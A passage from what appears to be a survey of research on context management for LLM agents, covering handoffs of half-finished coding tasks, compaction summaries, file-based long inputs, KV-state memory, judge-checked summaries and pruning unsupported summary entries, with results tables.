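Choosing reports by how often they finish the job at once can make the coordinator open many more records. Suppose there are 100 tasks with one place short, and each task has a 10 per cent chance of having a provider, spread evenly over 100 possible names. Asking about particular names completes the schedule immediately 9.5 per cent of the time, but the coordinator opens 9.1 records on average. If it asks about any provider instead, it almost never completes the schedule immediately but opens at most one record. A developer who scored agents on how often they answered without another tool call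 would choose to ask about particular names, which is the worse design.

The calculation assumes that records are independent and don't change, and that every report is accurate. If a specialist wrongly reports that an appointment has no provider, nothing prompts the coordinator to open that record, even though it could.

### Taking over half-finished code

Access to the source isn't enough to make a handoff efficient. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent partway through 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports with tests for each fix. They stopped it after its first code edit, its first test result, and its first edit following a failed test, which produced 181 handoffs. A second agent then took over with the code exactly as the first had left it.

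Qwen3.6-27B did the first part of every task, and three models served as successors. Every successor had the repository, the project's complete set of files. Some had only that, while others also received the first agent's trace, free-form notes, or structured notes with fixed fields for changed files, test results and doubts. The notes were written from the first agent's complete log, not from earlier notes, so they avoided the repeated compression that did the most damage in Yibo Liu's relays. In this table, steps are the median number of logged actions and tool outputs.

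| Successor received | Qwen solved | Qwen steps | Gemma solved | Gemma steps | Devstral solved | Devstral steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository only | 46.4% | 99 | 42.5% | 49 | 34.3% | 175 |
| Repository and trace | 52.5% | 41 | 49.2% | 21 | 49.2% | 73 |
| Repository and free notes | 51.4% | 53 | 44.2% | 33 | 43.6% | 123 |
| Repository and structured notes | 50.8% | 55 | 43.6% | 39 | 44.8% | 125 |

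The clearest benefit was that the successor needed fewer steps. The trace more than halved the number, and notes cut it by 20 to 46 per cent. With only the repository, a successor could see what had changed, but had to work out why and rerun tests to find out what had failed. The difference in solved tasks was smaller, and for notes it was statistically significant only with Devstral. Structured notes did no better overall than free-form ones.

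The solved rates need careful interpretation because in 61 of the 181 handoffs the code was already correct and the successor only had to avoid breaking it. In the 110 cases with unfinished work and no newly broken tests, successors with only the repository solved 13.6 to 23.6 per cent. With the best handoff for each model, they solved 23.6 to 28.2 per cent.

Giving successors the trace can also reduce the total number of prompt tokens they use, even though it makes the first prompt longer. The first prompt had a median of 87,000 characters with the trace and about 10,000 with notes. But successors with the trace used 50 to 59 per cent fewer prompt tokens in total than those with only the repository, because they took fewer steps. Qwen used even fewer with notes, while Gemma and Devstral used the fewest with the trace. However, these were interrupted tasks, and a trace from a much longer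 run might not fit in a context window.

### Files and searchable histories

A long document can also stay in a file until an agent needs part of it. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, put each long input in one or more text files and told the agent which files were available. The agent opened parts of them with ordinary search and reading commands. If its context reached a set limit, compaction reduced it to the original task and a short note on the agent's progress. The note could include pointers (the locations of files the agent would need) instead of repeating the files' contents.

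They compared this with putting the whole input in the prompt, on seven tests of long documents. Across the tests and context limits, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy changed by −0.4 to +40.0 percentage points, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose by 1.0 to 30.9. The amount of text the agents read and wrote stayed roughly the same as the documents grew, which suggests most questions needed only a small part of the source.

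The largest gains may exaggerate the benefit. Some inputs were longer than Claude Opus 4.5's window of 200,000 tokens, so the agent was partly being compared with a model that couldn't read everything. Several tests also involve finding a few sentences or numbers hidden in a long text, which suits an agent that can search. The agent would have much less to search for if asked how a theme develops through a novel.

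On six tests of long tasks, compaction changed Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by between −3.7 and +5.6 points compared with keeping the full history, and GPT-5.6 Sol's by between −3.3 and +4.4. Even writing a new note after every action lowered accuracy by at most 3.3 points on two coding tests. These losses look far smaller than those in Liu's relays, where each new agent had only a short note. The coding agents could still open the files they were working on, which probably explains part of the difference. On FRAMES, which asks questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, compaction lowered both models' accuracy at every limit.

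Belcak and colleagues estimate that compaction made the long tasks 2.2 to 8.8 times cheaper, but this assumes that providers would charge less for models with short windows. At current list prices, compaction reduced the cost of running Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified by 10 to 30 per cent but increased the cost of running GPT-5.6 Sol by 10 to 21 per cent.

They acknowledge that some tasks need old history. An agent that has watched a long series of coin tosses can't fit every result into a note of fixed length, so eventually it won't be able to say how any given toss landed. They argue for saving every message and letting the agent search the record, but they did not test this.

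*KVMEM* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent retrieve text from its history without processing it again. When a model reads text, it computes internal values for each token, called the KV state, which it uses when writing later words. Normally, the model has to recompute these values for any old text the agent retrieves. KVMEM stores the values for the whole history, divides them into blocks, and loads the blocks that seem most relevant at each step. On DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded 48.4 per cent of the time with KVMEM and 43.8 per cent with compaction alone.

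The stored values take up much more space than the text, and loading them takes time. The software also has to choose the right blocks, but a wrong choice isn't final, because a block it skips at one step is still available at the next.

### Checking a summary against the next few steps

A compaction summary has to be written before anyone knows what the agent will need. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gets around part of this problem by letting the agent continue for a few steps with its full history while another model call writes the summary. A judge then compares the summary with what the agent did.

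The judge checks whether the summary supports the same plan and contains the facts the agent used. In one search task, the agent had three candidates for a name, but the summary listed only Declan and Brian as awaiting verification and left out Tom, the right answer. An agent with the full history would have checked Tom next, which would have exposed the omission. If the judge finds a problem, the system repairs the summary using the agent's recent steps. If the repair fails, the system compacts the history again in the ordinary way.

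The baseline was ordinary compaction with the same prompt and limits, where the agent waits for the summary and accepts it. With two open models, the check raised accuracy by 2.6 to 8.8 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 1.3 to 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. Total running time also fell by 11 to 40 per cent because the agent no longer had to wait. In a separate test on coding tasks, letting the agent continue without checking the summary saved time but barely changed accuracy, so the accuracy gain came from the check. Most of the benefit remained when smaller models were used as judges.

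The judge rejected only 1.0 to 3.5 per cent of summaries on BrowseComp and 5.4 to 8.5 per cent on the coding tasks. It added less than 1 per cent to the running time, though the system needs enough spare computing power to run the agent and the summarizer at the same time.

The system's weakness is that it looks only a few steps ahead when it checks a summary, an average of 2.1 on BrowseComp and 3.7 on the coding tasks. It can't catch errors that appear after that. Chen and colleagues found that the first sign of a summary error appeared within two steps in all the BrowseComp cases they traced, and within three steps in 88 per cent of the coding cases. The true share of late errors could be higher, because a missing detail that matters 50 steps later is harder to trace back to a summary. The baseline was ordinary compaction, so the results don't show how close the checked summaries come to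 keeping the full history.

### Deleting what no observation supports

A summary can also mislead by adding unsupported content. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) examined 667 compaction summaries from AppWorld, written with the OpenClaw prompt that had lowered success rates in Min and colleagues' earlier tests. The prompt calls for decisions and unfinished work as well as facts. A judge model found no support for 3.4 per cent of the names, numbers and other exact identifiers, and for 67.7 per cent of the unfinished tasks. These figures are probably too high, because the judge tended to reject supported entries.

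They then traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent had carried out a specific entry in a summary, and 25 of those entries were unsupported or contradicted by what the apps had returned. In another AppWorld task, a user asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The summary recorded this as a decision to omit meditation, so the agent deleted the line instead of changing the answer to "no".

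Their repair works in three steps each time the system compacts the history:

1. The usual model writes a summary, and software splits it into entries.
2. Software retrieves passages from the apps' outputs that seem relevant to the entries. A judge model called Jev then estimates how likely it is that each entry contains information from those outputs or from the previous summary.
3. Software deletes entries that score below 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged.

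Each model attempted every task three times. These are the percentages of tasks it solved all three times, on AppWorld and on OfficeBench, a set of office jobs with documents, spreadsheets and email:

| Test and model | Full history | Ordinary summaries | Summaries after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6 | 64.3 | 73.2 |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8 | 55.4 | 62.5 |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8 | 68.4 | 73.7 |
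| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6 | 74.7 | 76.8 |

Deletion helped in all four comparisons, although the smallest gain was two tasks out of 95. Keeping the full history still did better in three of the four. The judge cost about $1.20 to $1.50 per 1,000 tasks, and the other models used slightly fewer tokens because the summaries were shorter. When the model that wrote the summaries also judged them, results were worse than with ordinary summaries in three of the four comparisons.

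Deleting the unsupported entries helps even though they were almost as accurate as the others. In a labelled sample, 90.6 per cent of them were correct, compared with 92.2 per cent of the supported ones. The deletion probably helps because the user's original instruction remains visible to the agent after compaction, and the agent has to read it once software has deleted the summary's version. In the habit-log case, the agent failed in two of three runs with the ordinary summary and in none after the deletion.

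The method would be riskier where the original instruction doesn't stay in view, such as in a long conversation where the user keeps adding requirements. Even in these tests, it sometimes deleted useful information, such as a note in one task that a text message should go only to newly registered people. GPT-5.6 Luna worked this out again from the instruction, but MiniMax-M3 failed in two of three runs. Deletion also can't restore anything the summary left out. And because the previous summary counts as a source, a false entry that passes once can be used as evidence for itself the next time.

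Belcak and colleagues, by contrast, found that the best notes in their trials included the agent's intentions and next steps. The two papers used different prompts and tasks, so their results don't settle whether a summary should contain plans. Labelling plans as plans might keep their benefit and reduce the risk that an agent treats them as facts, but neither paper tested this.

### Knowing what to look up

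An agent that can open the source still has to know that something is missing. A search based on a summary, like Ou and Lapata's retrieval, is unlikely to turn up what the summary left out. A handoff can help by listing the available sources and how much of each the sender read. If the message about the backup had given the log's location and noted that the sender had read only its first few lines, the next agent would have had a reason to open it.

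Citations make checking easier, but they can be wrong. Software can confirm that a cited passage exists, as Metropolitansky and Larson's checker does with its sentence numbers, but someone still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim. For example, a claim that a full disk caused the failure might cite the first lines of the log, which show only that the disk was 96 per cent full. The source can also change after an agent cites it. Adding citations at the end, as Anthropic's research system does, can expose an unsupported claim but not an omitted fact, because there is no sentence to cite a source for.

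Reading the source also takes time and money, which is why people use summaries. The cheapest order in which to open records isn't always obvious. In an example from Ao and colleagues, one record is certain to contain a usable provider but costs 10 to open, while another has a 90 per cent chance of containing one and costs 1. Opening the cheaper record first costs 2 on average, because the coordinator needs the expensive one only a tenth of the time. But this works only when the agent can tell whether it has found what it needs. A lawyer's agent that has to confirm that no document in a case mentions a payment may have to read every document, in which case the summaries save nothing.

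Agents may also accept a claim without checking it, as they did in Shekkizhar and colleagues' runs. A requirement that later agents must not miss should therefore be stated in the handoff itself, as in Sun and colleagues' repaired handoffs, with a pointer to the policy behind it.
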